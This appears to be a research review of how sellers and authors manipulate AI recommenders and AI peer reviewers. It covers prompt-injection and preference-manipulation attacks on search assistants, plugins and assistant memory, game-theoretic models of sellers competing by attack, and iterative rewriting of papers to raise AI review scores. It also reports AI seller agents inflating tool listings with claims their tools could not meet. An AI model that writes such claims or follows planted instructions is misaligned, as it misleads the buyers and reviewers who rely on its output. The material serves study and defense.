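A seller usually can't get gradients from a commercial assistant, so it matters whether text optimized on an open model also works on a commercial one. Jin and colleagues tested this with four older methods and the method from *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?* (2025), which searches for natural-looking tokens in two stages. They generated the text with Llama-3.1-8B, added it to home and kitchen listings, and asked the four commercial models to rank the listings.

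| Method used on Llama-3.1-8B | Target ranked first, range over the four commercial models |
|---|---|
| Token swaps (Kumar and Lakkaraju) | 30–34% |
| Text by an attacking model (Pfrommer and colleagues) | 30–35% |
| StealthRank | 39–44% |
| Two-stage token search | 41–49% |

Even gibberish worked about a third of the time on models it wasn't built for. These rates are measured against an unaltered listing, so they include any benefit from making the last entry longer or more conspicuous. Comparing the sequences with random characters of the same length would separate that benefit from the effect of the optimization.

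The two newer methods, which both aim for natural-looking text, transferred better than plain token swaps. One plausible reason is that models learn similar meanings from overlapping training data, while their reactions to meaningless strings depend more on chance differences in training. But readability isn't enough, because the attacking model's text was also fluent and did no better than the gibberish.

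CORE's arguments and fake reviews put the target first 77% to 84% of the time on the same products, but the comparison with older methods favors CORE. Its drafts received feedback from the model that ranked the products, while the older methods' text came from a much smaller one. CORE's own token sequence, which also came from Llama-3.1-8B, did no better than Kumar and Lakkaraju's. Most of CORE's advantage may therefore come from access to the ranking model, which any seller with a paid account can get.

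The choice of stand-in model also affects the attack's success rate. CORE's token sequence put the target first in GPT-4o's rankings 33% of the time when the stand-in was Llama-3.1-8B, 28% with Vicuna-13B and 24% with Mistral-7B.

Passages written for one model can also work on a system that fetches pages from the web. Pfrommer and colleagues posted copies of product pages containing passages written for GPT-4 Turbo, then gave the pages' addresses to Sonar Large Online, a model from the search company Perplexity. They repeated each passage 15 times throughout the page in case the system read only part of it. The passages closed 54% of the gap to first place, compared with 83% on GPT-4 Turbo.

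### What a catalog of ten products leaves out

All these shopping experiments ensured that the model saw the altered text. Kumar and Lakkaraju assumed that the search had already found the product, Jin and colleagues started from Amazon's top ten, and Pfrommer and colleagues supplied the page addresses. If a real search returned the page for 30% of relevant requests, and the added text put the product first in 80% of those, shoppers would see the product first in only 24% of relevant requests.

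The catalogs also contain just one text per product. A real assistant may also read independent reviews, forum posts and price comparisons, which the seller doesn't control. A fake review claiming that a $199 machine is the best value is less convincing when reviewers on three other pages complain about its price. An assistant that weighed its sources would probably resist such text better than one that sees only the listing, though an assistant that follows planted instructions might not.

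Real shoppers' requests also vary more than the single one Kumar and Lakkaraju optimized for. Shoppers might ask for a quiet coffee machine, a small one or a gift for someone who drinks only espresso. The operator can also change the system prompt or the model without notice. An attacker can partly prepare for varied requests by averaging the loss over many of them, just as shuffling the catalog prepared the sequences for different product orders. Zheng and colleagues did this with a handful of public questions, and their string worked on hundreds of others. However, they knew the layout of the judge's input, and a seller normally doesn't know the layout of a shopping assistant's input.

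Feedback is slower outside the laboratory. CORE can test a new draft within seconds, but a seller who edits a live page has to wait until the search system reads it again, and by then competitors' pages and prices may have changed. The seller can instead paste copies of the competing listings into a request to the same model and test drafts there, but this setup is only a guess at the real system. The live tests by Nestaas and colleagues used handwritten text and raised a camera's recommendation rate on Bing Copilot by 25 percentage points, compared with CORE's 80. The text and the models also differed, so the gap doesn't show how much of a laboratory gain would carry over to a real shop.

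## What happens when every seller can manipulate the recommender

A seller can gain from text that makes a model recommend their product, but rivals can write such text too. Nestaas and colleagues use the term preference manipulation attack for a web page or plugin description written to make a model favor the author's product over competitors'. The text may give the model an instruction, praise the product or make false accusations against a rival.

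### Attacks on live search engines and plugins

One attack raised a fictitious camera's recommendation rate on Bing Copilot to 59.4%, slightly above the 57.9% rate for real cameras from established brands. In another test, Bing chose between two fictitious cameras. It recommended both every time until one camera's page carried an attack, and then it recommended that camera 2.5 times as often as the other. Since the attacker's camera already had a 100% rate, the attack could help it only by making Bing recommend the rival less often.

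The planted text doesn't have to be on the seller's own page. Nestaas and colleagues put text on one news page to make Bing cite only a different, fictitious newspaper. The attack worked at most 25% of the time, compared with 95% to 100% for direct attacks. But in 80% of the successful cases Bing never mentioned the page with the planted text, so the newspaper could have denied involvement.

Most of these tests used queries that named the researchers' own site. To see whether attacks also worked in an ordinary search, the researchers added a footnote to their lab's GitHub page claiming that the page was the only reliable source about the lab. Three models available through Perplexity repeated the claim in all 23 trials in which they read the page. Claude 3 Opus cited the lab's official website in five of its seven answers, and in four of those it warned users not to trust the site.

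Plugins are outside services that a chatbot can call, and the model chooses among them by reading their descriptions. An attack made a news plugin up to 7.2 times as likely to be chosen as its competitors. Ordinary praise had no effect, but wild exaggeration worked, such as a claim that the developers of all the other plugins were involved in human trafficking and money laundering.

These results are for systems from 2024. Microsoft added protections to Bing after the researchers reported the problem in March 2024. OpenAI has replaced its plugin store, and both companies have moved to newer models.

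### Tests of AI shopping agents

Some later models resist such attacks well. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) put six kinds of manipulation into the descriptions of simulated restaurants and contractors, then measured how much AI buyers paid the manipulative businesses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted. With GPT-4o and two small open models, planted instructions often redirected every payment to the attacker.

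Persuasion spread over several pages can also make agents overspend. In an example from *AgentLAB* (2026), an agent that was supposed to be frugal saw slogans about premium quality in its search results and on product pages. It spent $49.99 when the cheapest option cost $13.71.

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured how much money one added sentence is worth. They gave a model two matched products, added a claim such as "Chosen by over 1,000 customers" to one, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. With each of six claims, the model chose the product with the claim at least 95% of the time at equal prices, but the price premiums that canceled out these claims ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. With the strongest claim, a seller could charge about $121 for headphones that a rival sells for $100 and still win half the sales. The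 main model tested was GPT-4o, which is now old.

None of these studies repeats the original attacks on a current search engine. The studies suggest that crude instructions work less often on newer models, but that plausible claims about a product remain a problem.

### Why each seller attacks and both end up worse off

Nestaas and colleagues argue that sellers face a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by acting selfishly but both would do better if neither did. Their argument depends on four premises. A seller must do better by attacking than by staying honest, both when its rival is honest and when its rival attacks. Each seller must be worse off when everyone attacks than when everyone is honest. The sellers must also be unable to make a binding agreement not to attack.

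*Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines* (Hu, 2025) models this with two sellers. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose two sellers of coffee machines normally split $10,000 a month in profit. An attack costs $500 a month and works half the time. If only one seller's attack works, that seller takes the whole market. If both attacks work, the recommendations become so bad that 60% of the profit disappears, and the sellers split the remaining $4,000.

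A seller who attacks alone gets $10,000 half the time and $5,000 the other half, which averages $7,500, or $7,000 after the $500 cost of attacking. If both sellers attack, each is equally likely to get $10,000, $5,000, $2,000 or nothing, which averages $4,250, or $3,750 after the cost.

| | B is honest | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A is honest | A $5,000, B $5,000 | A $2,500, B $7,000 |
| A attacks | A $7,000, B $2,500 | A $3,750, B $3,750 |

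A earns $2,000 more by attacking if B is honest, and $1,250 more if B attacks. The same is true for B, so both attack, and each earns $1,250 less than if both had been honest.

### Penalties, repeated dealings and unequal skill

The cost of an attack is unlikely to stop anyone. Hu cites computing costs of about $15 to $450 for the experiments by Pfrommer and colleagues, which covered 50 product categories. A penalty could deter sellers if they expected to get caught. In the example, attacking an honest rival brings in an extra $2,000 a month. If the search company catches an attacker in 10% of months, the penalty has to cost the seller at least $20,000, or four months of honest profit. If it catches an attacker in half of months, $4,000 is enough.

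Sellers who compete month after month can also deter each other. Suppose each is honest until the other attacks, and then attacks forever. A seller who breaks the peace gains $2,000 this month and loses $1,250 in every later month. Hu's condition for lasting peace is

*δ* ≥ (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *Q*),

where *δ* is the present value of a dollar earned next month, *T* is the profit from attacking alone, *R* is the profit when both are honest and *Q* is the profit when both attack. Here the threshold is 2,000 / 3,250, or about 0.62. An established company values next month's dollar at far more than 62 cents, so it should keep the peace. A seller with only an even chance of still being in business next month should attack.

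This result depends on each seller seeing what the other does, which Hu acknowledges is a best case for cooperation. Real sellers whose rankings fall can't always tell whether the cause is a rival's hidden text, a new model or a better product. An online marketplace may also have hundreds of sellers, many of whom can close one account and open another.

Making attacks less reliable doesn't always discourage them. In the example, a seller who values next month's dollar at 60 cents would attack if attacks worked half the time, but not if they always worked. An attack that always works gains more at first, but the rival's retaliation also always works, and it costs the seller $3,500 a month instead of $1,250. A defense that cuts the success rate from 100% to 50% could therefore lead to attacks that wouldn't otherwise have happened. If it cut the rate to 10%, attacking an honest rival would bring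 in just enough to cover the $500 cost. Hu also shows that if weak attacks cost almost nothing, they can remain worthwhile however rarely they succeed.

A seller who is better at manipulating the recommender may no longer face a dilemma. If A's attacks work 80% of the time and B's only 20%, with everything else unchanged, A earns about $7,020 a month and B about $1,020 when both attack. A earns more than it would if neither attacked, so it has no reason to want an agreement to stop attacking. B still attacks because it would earn only $1,000 if A attacked and it didn't.

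Buyers may also abandon a recommender that gives bad advice. Even if all of them left whenever both attacks worked, a seller facing an attacker would still earn more by attacking ($3,250) than by not attacking ($2,500). The threat of losing buyers makes it easier for sellers to keep refraining from attacks, because it lowers the threshold for *δ* from 0.62 to 0.53. The threat is weaker with many sellers, because each attacker keeps the gain from its attack while all the sellers share the lost business.

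### What happened when several sellers attacked at once

Nestaas and colleagues asked Bing Copilot and Perplexity to choose among four competing products, and increased the number of pages with attacks from zero to four. They report that recommendation rates fell overall as attacks spread, and that an honest seller always had a reason to start attacking too.

The numbers printed on their graphs don't fully support the second claim. The paper doesn't define these numbers, but they most likely show how a seller's recommendation rate changes when that seller starts to attack. The table gives them in percentage points.

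| System | First attacker | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Copilot | 0 | +32 | +28 | −16 |
| Perplexity, default model | 0 | +26 | +41 | −5 |
| Perplexity, Mistral Large | +18 | +29 | +28 | −32 |
| Perplexity, Claude 3 Opus | −5 | +17 | −7 | −99 |

On this reading, the second seller to attack gained on every system, but the last honest seller did better by not attacking. The effect was extreme with Claude 3 Opus, which often refused to recommend anything when it found several attacks. It recommended the last honest seller's product almost every time, but almost never did so if that seller attacked too. When a model reacts this way, the last honest seller is better off staying honest, so the second premise of the dilemma fails.

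The results for plugins also varied by model. Claude 3 Opus normally chose a neutral news plugin that drew on many sources. A single attacker could override that choice, but when several plugins attacked, Claude went back to the neutral one or chose none. With GPT-4 Turbo, a plugin always gained by attacking, although the model selected the competing plugins less often overall when several attacked.

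These were small, controlled contests, and *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a critical survey, points out that they don't show where competition on the open web would settle. Gains from ordinary optimization for AI search shrank similarly in simulations in *Beyond the Vacuum* (2026), where pages optimized with a single strategy lost visibility as more competitors optimized. When 80% of competitors had optimized, those pages were less visible than when none had.

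### When AI agents write all the listings

*Toolflation* (Tang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) studied competition among much newer models. The researchers built two markets, each with ten real tools that retrieve data from Amazon or Instagram. An AI agent managed each tool's listing and could rewrite it before each of 19 rounds. It was told to get the tool selected more often, with no mention of honesty or rivals. AI buyers then read the listings and picked a tool for each of 360 questions. The researchers had already run every tool on every question, so they knew which choices would succeed.

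Whichever of the five models they used, the sellers came to promise more data in their listings, including data that the tools usually failed to return. The table shows how often buyers chose the most capable tool.

| Who wrote the listings | Amazon | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| The original vendors | 63% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 75% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 49% | 65% |
| Grok 4.6 | 47% | 43% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21% | 86% |
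| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 11% | 16% |

These figures are averages over two AI buyers, whose choices sometimes differed sharply. With GPT-5.6 Sol writing the Amazon listings, one buyer chose the best tool 90% of the time and the other 8%.

Buyers suffered serious harm only when Gemini 3.8 Flash was the seller. About half of the claims in its listings did not appear in the sample output the seller had seen, and the sellers copied one another until their listings were nearly alike. Buyers then mostly chose whichever tool came first in a shuffled list. Their success rate fell from about 89% to 30% on Amazon, where random choice would have given 28%, and from 77% to 40% on Instagram. With the other four models, the success rate never ended more than seven points below where it started, and it rose in 11 of 16 markets, perhaps because longer lists of features helped buyers identify the capable tools.

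The buyers in this market had to pick a tool every time, so the sellers as a group couldn't lose and weren't in a prisoner's dilemma. Inflated claims harmed the buyers by moving business from good tools to bad ones. Real buyers could leave, which would eventually hurt the sellers too.

The Gemini sellers exaggerated only mildly when asked, in one added sentence, to claim nothing beyond what their tools return. A vendor has little reason to add that sentence if competitors leave it out.

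### Companies that plant instructions in an assistant's memory

The best-documented commercial cases involve links rather than web pages. Many assistants store facts about a user and apply them in later conversations. Microsoft (2026) found companies using "Summarize with AI" buttons to write to this memory. Clicking the button opens the user's assistant with a pre-filled prompt that asks for a summary of the page and tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. When the user asks for advice weeks later, the recommendation may reflect the stored note.

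Over 60 days, Microsoft's security researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies, in fields including health, finance and legal services. All the companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. Some prompts inserted entire passages of marketing copy. Microsoft traced the trend to ready-made tools such as CiteMET, which supplies code for the buttons and is marketed as a way to build a "presence in AI memory."

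This is strong evidence that companies are trying to manipulate recommendations, but Microsoft doesn't report how many people clicked the links or whether any recommendation changed. It says effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce some of the behavior in its own Copilot. Microsoft also sells software for finding such links, which gives it an interest in publicizing them.

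The method avoids one obstacle that a web page faces, because the prompt arrives as the user's own message and a model that ranks instructions by source may treat it as a legitimate request. Competitors are also less likely to retaliate, since they can't see what a customer's assistant has stored.

Claims by marketing companies deserve more caution. Genezio's *Are Brands Using Prompt Injection to Manipulate ChatGPT Recommendations?* describes marketers hiding commands in web pages to promote a brand or suppress a rival, but names no brand that has done so. It also warns, without a source or an example, that AI companies permanently blacklist offending sites. Genezio sells a service for improving how brands appear in AI answers, so it benefits if companies worry about the subject.

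### Search rules, penalties and the law

Google's spam policies explicitly cover attempts to manipulate AI-generated answers in its search engine. They also ban hiding text from visitors to influence search, such as by using white text on a white background or a font size of zero. Sites that break the rules may rank lower or disappear from the results. According to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026), Google added the wording about AI answers on May 15, 2026, to clarify that its existing rules already applied to them.

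The policy doesn't name any site that Google has penalized for targeting AI answers. Without such cases, a seller can't estimate the chance of getting caught. In the two-seller example, that chance determined how large a penalty had to be. The rules apply only to Google Search, so they probably don't cover a button that writes to the memory of another company's assistant.

Microsoft has responded by filtering known attack patterns in Copilot, separating outside content from the user's instructions, and letting users view and delete stored memories. Its report doesn't name the 31 companies or describe any penalty for them.

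A platform could also change what it rewards. Tang and colleagues suggest that a tool marketplace should publish its own record of what each tool returns next to the seller's description. False claims would then be easy to check, and honest sellers with good tools would benefit from the comparison. *Mechanism Design for Generative Engines* (2026) tested a related idea in simulations by rewarding pages for sourced facts and penalizing suspicious text. This led to more substantial rewriting and better answers than conventional defenses.

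US law already covers some of this conduct, since the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices and companies can sue competitors for false advertising. A plugin description that falsely accuses rivals of human trafficking would be a fairly clear target. A hidden command to recommend a product is harder to classify, because it may make no factual claim and the buyer never reads it. The buyer gets the misleading statement in the assistant's words, so a regulator would have to connect it to the seller's text. Genezio says the commission treats such hidden manipulation as a deceptive practice, but cites no ruling or enforcement action.

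## Visible rewriting that pleases an AI judge, and where manipulation begins

Authors can raise the score an AI reviewer gives their paper by rewriting text that every reader can see. Two studies from June 2026 raised scores this way. Yang and colleagues reworked the presentation of whole papers, and Li and colleagues changed only the abstract.

### Rewriting a paper with its reviewer's help

Yang and colleagues collected more than 500 recent AI preprints. They left out published papers, which the models might have seen in training, and papers with very high or very low scores. An AI agent could reframe and reword the text but could not change the data, figures, equations or proofs.

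The process begins with three AI reviews of the original paper, followed by up to eight rounds of revision. Each round has six steps:

1. The agent lists the complaints and compliments that recur in the reviews.
2. It chooses from more than 20 strategies, such as comparing the paper more explicitly with earlier work. It avoids strategies that have backfired and protects the strengths that reviewers praised.
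3. It edits the paper and produces a new PDF.
4. The AI reviewer reviews the new version three times.
5. A separate model compares the new reviews with the original ones.
6. The system keeps the new version if it beats the best one so far.

In step 5, the comparing model estimates two changes on a scale from −10 to +10. One is how much stronger the praise has become (*Δ*strength), and the other is how much harsher the criticism has become (*Δ*severity). A draft stays in the running only if *Δ*strength is above 1, *Δ*severity is below 1, and the first exceeds the second by more than 0.8. It then gets a selection score:

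selection score = 0.8 × mean rating + 0.2 × (*Δ*strength − *Δ*severity).

Suppose a draft averages 5 out of 10, with praise up by 2.5 and severity down by 1. Its selection score is 4.0 + 0.7 = 4.7, so it replaces an earlier draft that scored 4.5.

| AI reviewer | Mean rating before | Mean rating after | Papers that gained at least one point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.80 | 5.27 | 87.0% |
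| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.18 | 5.42 | 79.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 5.12 | 6.03 | 58.4% |
| Average of the three | 4.37 | 5.57 | 75.1% |

The mean gain was 1.21 points. On the ICLR scale the reviewers used, 5 is just below the acceptance threshold and 6 is just above it, so the typical paper moved from a rejection to a borderline case. Scores leveled off at around 5.0 to 5.5 for papers with concrete gaps in their experiments, such as tests on a single dataset.

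Chance explains little of this. Ratings of the same paper had a standard deviation of at most 0.28 points. Choosing the highest-rated of eight equally good drafts would therefore add only about 0.2 points, even with Sonnet 4, the least consistent reviewer.

The rewrites raised scores less with reviewers the agent hadn't practiced on. In a smaller test, the mean gain was 1.42 points with the practice reviewer and 0.88 with a different one. Papers tuned for GPT-5-mini gained only 0.13 points from Sonnet 4.5. All three models date from 2025, so the exact numbers may not hold for current reviewers.

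### How much ordinary revision explains

Yang and colleagues compared their method with three simpler ones on a subset of the papers. The table shows the mean gain, followed by the share of papers that gained at least one point.

| Method | Sonnet 4 | Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One rewrite of the whole paper | 0.33; 30% | 0.25; 28% |
| Eight rounds on the abstract only | 0.46; 37% | 0.27; 30% |
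| Eight rounds on the whole paper, with a fixed set of strategies | 0.90; 53% | 0.55; 42% |
| The full method | 1.53; 87% | 1.02; 73% |

The third method is closest to what a diligent author might do. Its agent received as many AI reviews as the agent in the full method, but it wasn't told to game the reviewer and didn't choose its strategies in response to the feedback. It still achieved more than half of the full method's gain. An author who keeps revising a draft with an AI's help could therefore get much of the benefit without thinking of it as an attack.

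Polishing the prose seems to matter less. Rounds that included it produced a new best version 27.8% of the time, slightly below the 30.8% average for all rounds. The rate was 49.3% for rounds that repositioned the paper against related work and 44.9% for those that expanded the discussion. But most rounds combined several strategies, so these rates don't isolate the effect of any one.

Baumann and colleagues found a similar effect from a single rewrite, a practice they call "paper laundering" in *Position*, which argues that today's AI shouldn't write peer reviews. The rewrite raised AI scores by 0.45 points on average, according to the survey by Wang and colleagues. The survey also cites a study in which repeated revision against an AI reviewer didn't consistently help.

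### Stressing strengths works better than answering weaknesses

The reviewers' praise grew stronger in 86.1% of rounds. Their criticism became milder in 68.4% and harsher in 31.6%. Sometimes stronger praise and harsher criticism came in the same round. Criticism became harsher even in 15.8% of the rounds that raised the overall score.

One likely reason is that the AI reviewers tended to repeat a paper's description of itself. Yang and colleagues give the example of a paper that proposed a new way to measure data quality after compression and tested it on only two datasets. The paper first scored 3, partly because the reviewer wanted a broader evaluation. The agent then described the two datasets as "complementary data regimes." The next review used the same phrase as praise and still mentioned the narrow testing, but in milder terms. The paper's final score was 6.

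The agent also added limitations of its own choosing to the discussion. The new review dropped three of the six original criticisms and raised two new ones, both of which matched limitations the agent had added.

Yang and colleagues say that this paper's scientific content didn't change, but their own account makes that doubtful. One criticism the reviewer dropped was that the paper had no analysis of computing cost, and the agent had added one to the discussion. If that analysis was sound, the reviewer was right to drop the complaint. The agent also restated an existing result as a formal proposition with a proof, although the rules were supposed to keep proofs fixed.

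A human check raises the same doubt about other papers. Three people compared 30 pairs of original and rewritten papers without knowing which was which, and judged the scientific content to be preserved in 20 pairs. On a scale from 0 (materially different) to 2 (the same), the experimental setup averaged 1.93, but the conclusions and main claims averaged 0.97. A good reviewer should penalize a paper that claims more on the same evidence, though Yang and colleagues treat this as a difference in framing. The study therefore shows that AI reviewers reward a mixture of better framing, bigger claims and perhaps a few real improvements.

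### Changing only the abstract

Li and colleagues controlled their comparison more tightly by changing only the abstract. They tested 40 rejected ICLR submissions, 40 rejected papers from a conference for AI-written research, and 20 medical articles from *Nature Communications*. The reviewers were GPT 5.4 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash.

A model rewrote abstracts in three ways. The first kept the meaning as close to the original as possible, the second produced a new abstract from a summary of the full paper, and the third described the contribution more assertively. In each of five steps, the model wrote four candidates, and the AI reviewer rated each candidate three times.

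Li and colleagues tested whether a rewrite had worked by applying the Wilcoxon rank-sum test to eight ratings from before it and eight from after. In one example, the old ratings are 3, 4, 4, 4, 5, 4, 4 and 3, and the new ones are 5, 5, 5, 6, 5, 5, 5 and 5. If these 16 ratings were split at random into two groups of eight, the second group would rank this far above the first only about 0.06% of the time, which is below the 5% cutoff.

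The strongest attack's success rate on conference papers was about 38% overall. It was above 50% for papers the AI had originally rated below 4, a clear rejection, and below 30% for those rated from 4 up to 7. Some of that difference may be regression to the mean, since a paper with unluckily low first ratings tends to score higher next time. Averaging eight ratings limits this effect but doesn't remove it.

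Among successful rewrites, the average gain was 1.31 points with Gemini and 0.88 with GPT. The 1.21 points that Yang and colleagues report also include failures, so rewriting the whole paper was considerably more effective, even though the figures are similar.

Better prose doesn't seem to explain why new abstracts raised review scores. Scores for soundness and contribution rose more than scores for presentation, and the fully rewritten abstracts were slightly less fluent by a standard measure. Soundness concerns a paper's methods and evidence, which an abstract can describe but can't change.

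The attack took about five minutes and cost about $1 per conference paper. On one paper where the cheap version had failed, spending about 17 times as much raised the rating by roughly another point. Authors with more money can therefore buy a better chance of success, though most research groups can easily afford $17.

Journal articles were harder to manipulate. The rewrites worked on four of the 20 *Nature Communications* articles with Gemini and one with GPT. A test with a 5% cutoff would produce one success in 20 by chance. These articles were about twice as long as the conference papers, so the abstract was a smaller part of the model's input.

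### From an inflated review to an editor

Li and colleagues also report that inflated AI reviews could lead the people who read them to shift their editorial recommendations from rejection toward acceptance. The hidden-text experiments stopped at the AI's review, so this finding is one step closer to a real decision. Rewriting also made the AI's ratings of a paper more consistent, which an editor may take as a sign that the verdict is reliable.

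A recommendation to accept a paper doesn't guarantee its acceptance, and Wang and colleagues describe the evidence that manipulation changes official decisions as limited. They cite an analysis of ICLR 2024 in which papers with an AI-assisted review were accepted 3.1 percentage points more often than similar papers without one, and 4.9 points more often among borderline papers. The researchers had to infer which reviews involved AI, and the pattern could arise without manipulation because the AI-assisted reviews were slightly more lenient anyway. But it suggests that a more lenient AI review can matter most for borderline papers, and rewriting is likely to move many weak papers into that group.

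### The same practice in commerce

Businesses rewrite web pages or product listings so that AI-written answers cite or recommend them more, a practice called generative engine optimization. Aggarwal and colleagues introduced the term in *GEO* (2023). They gave GPT-3.5 the top five Google results for each query, rewrote one of them, and measured how much of the answer drew on it, giving more weight to passages that came earlier in the answer.

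An unaltered page had an average share of 19.3%. Adding quotations raised this to 27.2%, adding statistics to 25.2% and citing sources to 24.6%, while keyword stuffing lowered it to 17.7%. The gain from quotations is a relative increase of about 41%, which marketers often quote as a general promise of 40% more visibility. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* points out that the experiment had already placed the page in front of the model. The experiment also had no strong check that the added statistics were true.

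Later tests were much less encouraging. The survey cites a benchmark in which only three of 54 combinations of method and subject area gave a significant improvement. In another test, which included the search step, rewriting the body of a page reduced its final citations by about 6%, partly because the search found the page less often. *Think Before Writing* (2026) found that simple wording tactics didn't reliably beat the original page. With one model, they cut visibility from 5.20% to between 2.75% and 3.72%.

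In *E-GEO*, Bagga, Farias and colleagues (2025) tested product listings on newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They took shoppers' requests from a Reddit forum about durable products and paired each with ten Amazon listings. GPT-4.1 rewrote one of the ten without seeing the request, and the researchers measured how many places that listing moved in the ranking. They tried fifteen popular rewriting styles.

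Most of the styles lowered a product's rank. On average across five ranking models, an advertising style lowered it by 1.8 places and an authoritative tone by 0.6. The best style, which imitated the format of a model's own output, raised it by only 0.14 places.

Bagga and colleagues then had another model revise the rewriting instructions based on the resulting ranks. From fifteen starting points, the instructions converged on similar advice: keep the facts, match what buyers are likely to want, include relevant keywords and make the text easy to scan. The average gain was still modest, at most about 0.3 places. Asking GPT-5 in one sentence for a better-ranking description gained 0.56 places, so the choice of rewriting model mattered more than elaborate instructions.

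So the tactics that worked in 2023 did not reliably predict what would work on later shopping models. The two experiments also measured different things, a share of an answer in one and a product's rank in the other. A seller who wants a lasting advantage would do better to describe the product accurately than to learn tricks.

### Four hard cases

Under the working definition, text manipulates an AI judge when it shifts the verdict without a matching change in merit. This definition wrongly includes some rewrites that only make a paper clearer. Suppose experts would give a paper a 6, but an AI reviewer misreads its muddled abstract and gives it a 4. The author then clarifies the abstract, and the score rises to 6. The definition counts this as manipulation because the score changed and the paper's merit didn't, even though the new score is the right one.

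The definition should therefore cover only shifts that move the verdict away from the item's merit. This excludes the clearer abstract, but applying it requires knowing the merit, which is usually in dispute. Three simpler criteria avoid that problem, but each misclassifies some cases.

| Edit | Does the evidence stay fixed? | Would the author disclose it? | Would it also move an informed human? |
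|---|---|---|---|
| A clearer abstract | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the old one was confusing |
| A paper that an AI rewrites to please an AI reviewer | Mostly | Perhaps | Sometimes |
| True statistics, added because models like them | No | Probably | Only if they are relevant |
| A visible sentence telling the model to favor the item | Yes | It is already in view | No |

Researchers need to **hold the evidence fixed** in experiments to rule out the possibility that a score rose because the science improved. As a test of wrongdoing, though, this criterion is both too broad and too narrow. A clearer abstract would count as wrongdoing along with a visible command, since both raise a score on unchanged evidence. Adding a true but irrelevant statistic would not, because it is new information. For example, a kettle seller could add that the factory has 312 employees. This would pass the test even if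 it raised the kettle's rank, though it tells the buyer nothing about the kettle.

**Willingness to disclose** is a good test of manipulation for hidden requests for praise, which fail as soon as the author admits to them. It is a poor test for visible text, because a command in plain view is already disclosed but still tries to control the verdict. Disclosure also depends on local custom. If a conference encourages authors to get AI feedback before the deadline, an author can readily admit to eight rounds of it, but a researcher who used a model only to correct their English may keep quiet for fear of prejudice.

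A better test is whether the edit would still work if the judge knew why the author had made it. A clear explanation would, but a limitation planted to distract from a worse one probably wouldn't. Current models are poor subjects for this test, because some of the AI reviewers in the hidden-text experiments reported a planted instruction and changed their verdict anyway.

**An informed human would also be moved.** This criterion handles the visible command best, since no shopper buys a coffee machine because its listing tells AI models to rank it first. Addressing a model isn't wrong in itself by this criterion. A sentence that tells AI assistants where to find the warranty terms is harmless, and a person might find it useful too.

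However, people can be fooled too. Human readers seldom found the fake product reviews that Jin and colleagues tested suspicious, so those reviews would pass the criterion if "informed" meant only that the reader had seen the whole listing. If it means that the reader knows which claims are true and how much they matter, the criterion again depends on the item's real merit. Useful changes can also fail the criterion. For example, a table of dimensions might help a model compare products but make no difference to a person who has already studied the photographs.

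Human judgment may not be the best standard for research papers either. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found that AI reviews beat reviews by well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct. If so, an edit that raises the AI's score but not the person's may sometimes reveal a strength that the person missed. But an AI that writes good reviews can still be easy to manipulate, so a higher score from it isn't always correct.

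*Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* proposes four tests and requires an edit to pass all of them. The facts must stay true, the evidence must be checkable, the text must not give the model hidden commands, and the seller must disclose any commercial interest and treat rivals fairly. These tests catch fake reviews and inflated claims, but a paper that went through eight rounds of tuning can still pass because each sentence in the final version may be true.

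### The case that this is good writing

Authors have always written with reviewers in mind. They study the conference, put the main result where a tired reviewer will see it, and explain why they left an experiment out. Many of the strategies that Yang and colleagues used, such as listing the contributions and comparing them with earlier work, would be sensible advice to a student. The researchers acknowledge that there is "no clean line between clarification and manipulation."

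The shopping results support this view. Bagga and colleagues told the ranking models to flag manipulative listings and move them down, then searched for rewriting instructions that would raise a product's rank without getting its listing flagged. When the instructions started with extreme superlatives, every listing was flagged and the product fell 4.14 places with GPT-5. After optimization, the instructions called for a neutral tone without exaggeration, the models flagged fewer than 8% of the listings, and the product rose 0.52 places. They conclude that when ranking models penalize manipulation, gains from rewriting reflect better content.

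That result is encouraging, but the ranking model flags only what it detects, so a false claim in a calm tone could escape it. In a separate check, three volunteers rated ordinary rewrites an average of 91 out of 100 for faithfulness to the original listing.

### The case that it corrupts the judgment

AI reviewers can respond to wording while missing damage to the science, which weakens the good-writing defense. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment on 133 accepted papers, in which researchers made 391 edits that broke the link between a claim and its support. These edits didn't change the AI reviewers' scores significantly more than harmless edits did, yet irrelevant changes in wording affected the scores. This gives authors a reason to work on framing instead of running another experiment.

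There is also little sign that the AI reviewers were generally too harsh, which would make the higher scores a correction. When Yang and colleagues ran their three models on 64 older ICLR papers with known human scores, the models gave the rejected papers about 0.5 to 0.7 points more than people had. Raising such scores would usually move them further from the human scores.

Claiming novelty could be one way for authors to get higher scores from an AI judge. *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?* (Kousha and Thelwall, 2026) examined 99,245 journal articles submitted to the UK's national research assessment. Abstracts with phrases claiming novelty got higher average scores from ChatGPT in all four broad subject groups. In 30 of 34 fields, the difference was larger for originality than for significance or rigor. This doesn't prove that the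 phrases raised the scores, because researchers whose work is more original have better reason to use them. If authors start adding such phrases to please the model, however, the phrases will become a less reliable sign of original work.

The strongest reason for concern is repeated searching for a higher score. An author who generates twenty abstracts and keeps the one an AI reviewer scores highest is selecting for the reviewer's mistakes as well as for clarity, whereas someone who rewrites an abstract once to make it clearer is relying on their own sense of what a reader needs. The more drafts an author tries, the more likely one of them exploits a mistake.

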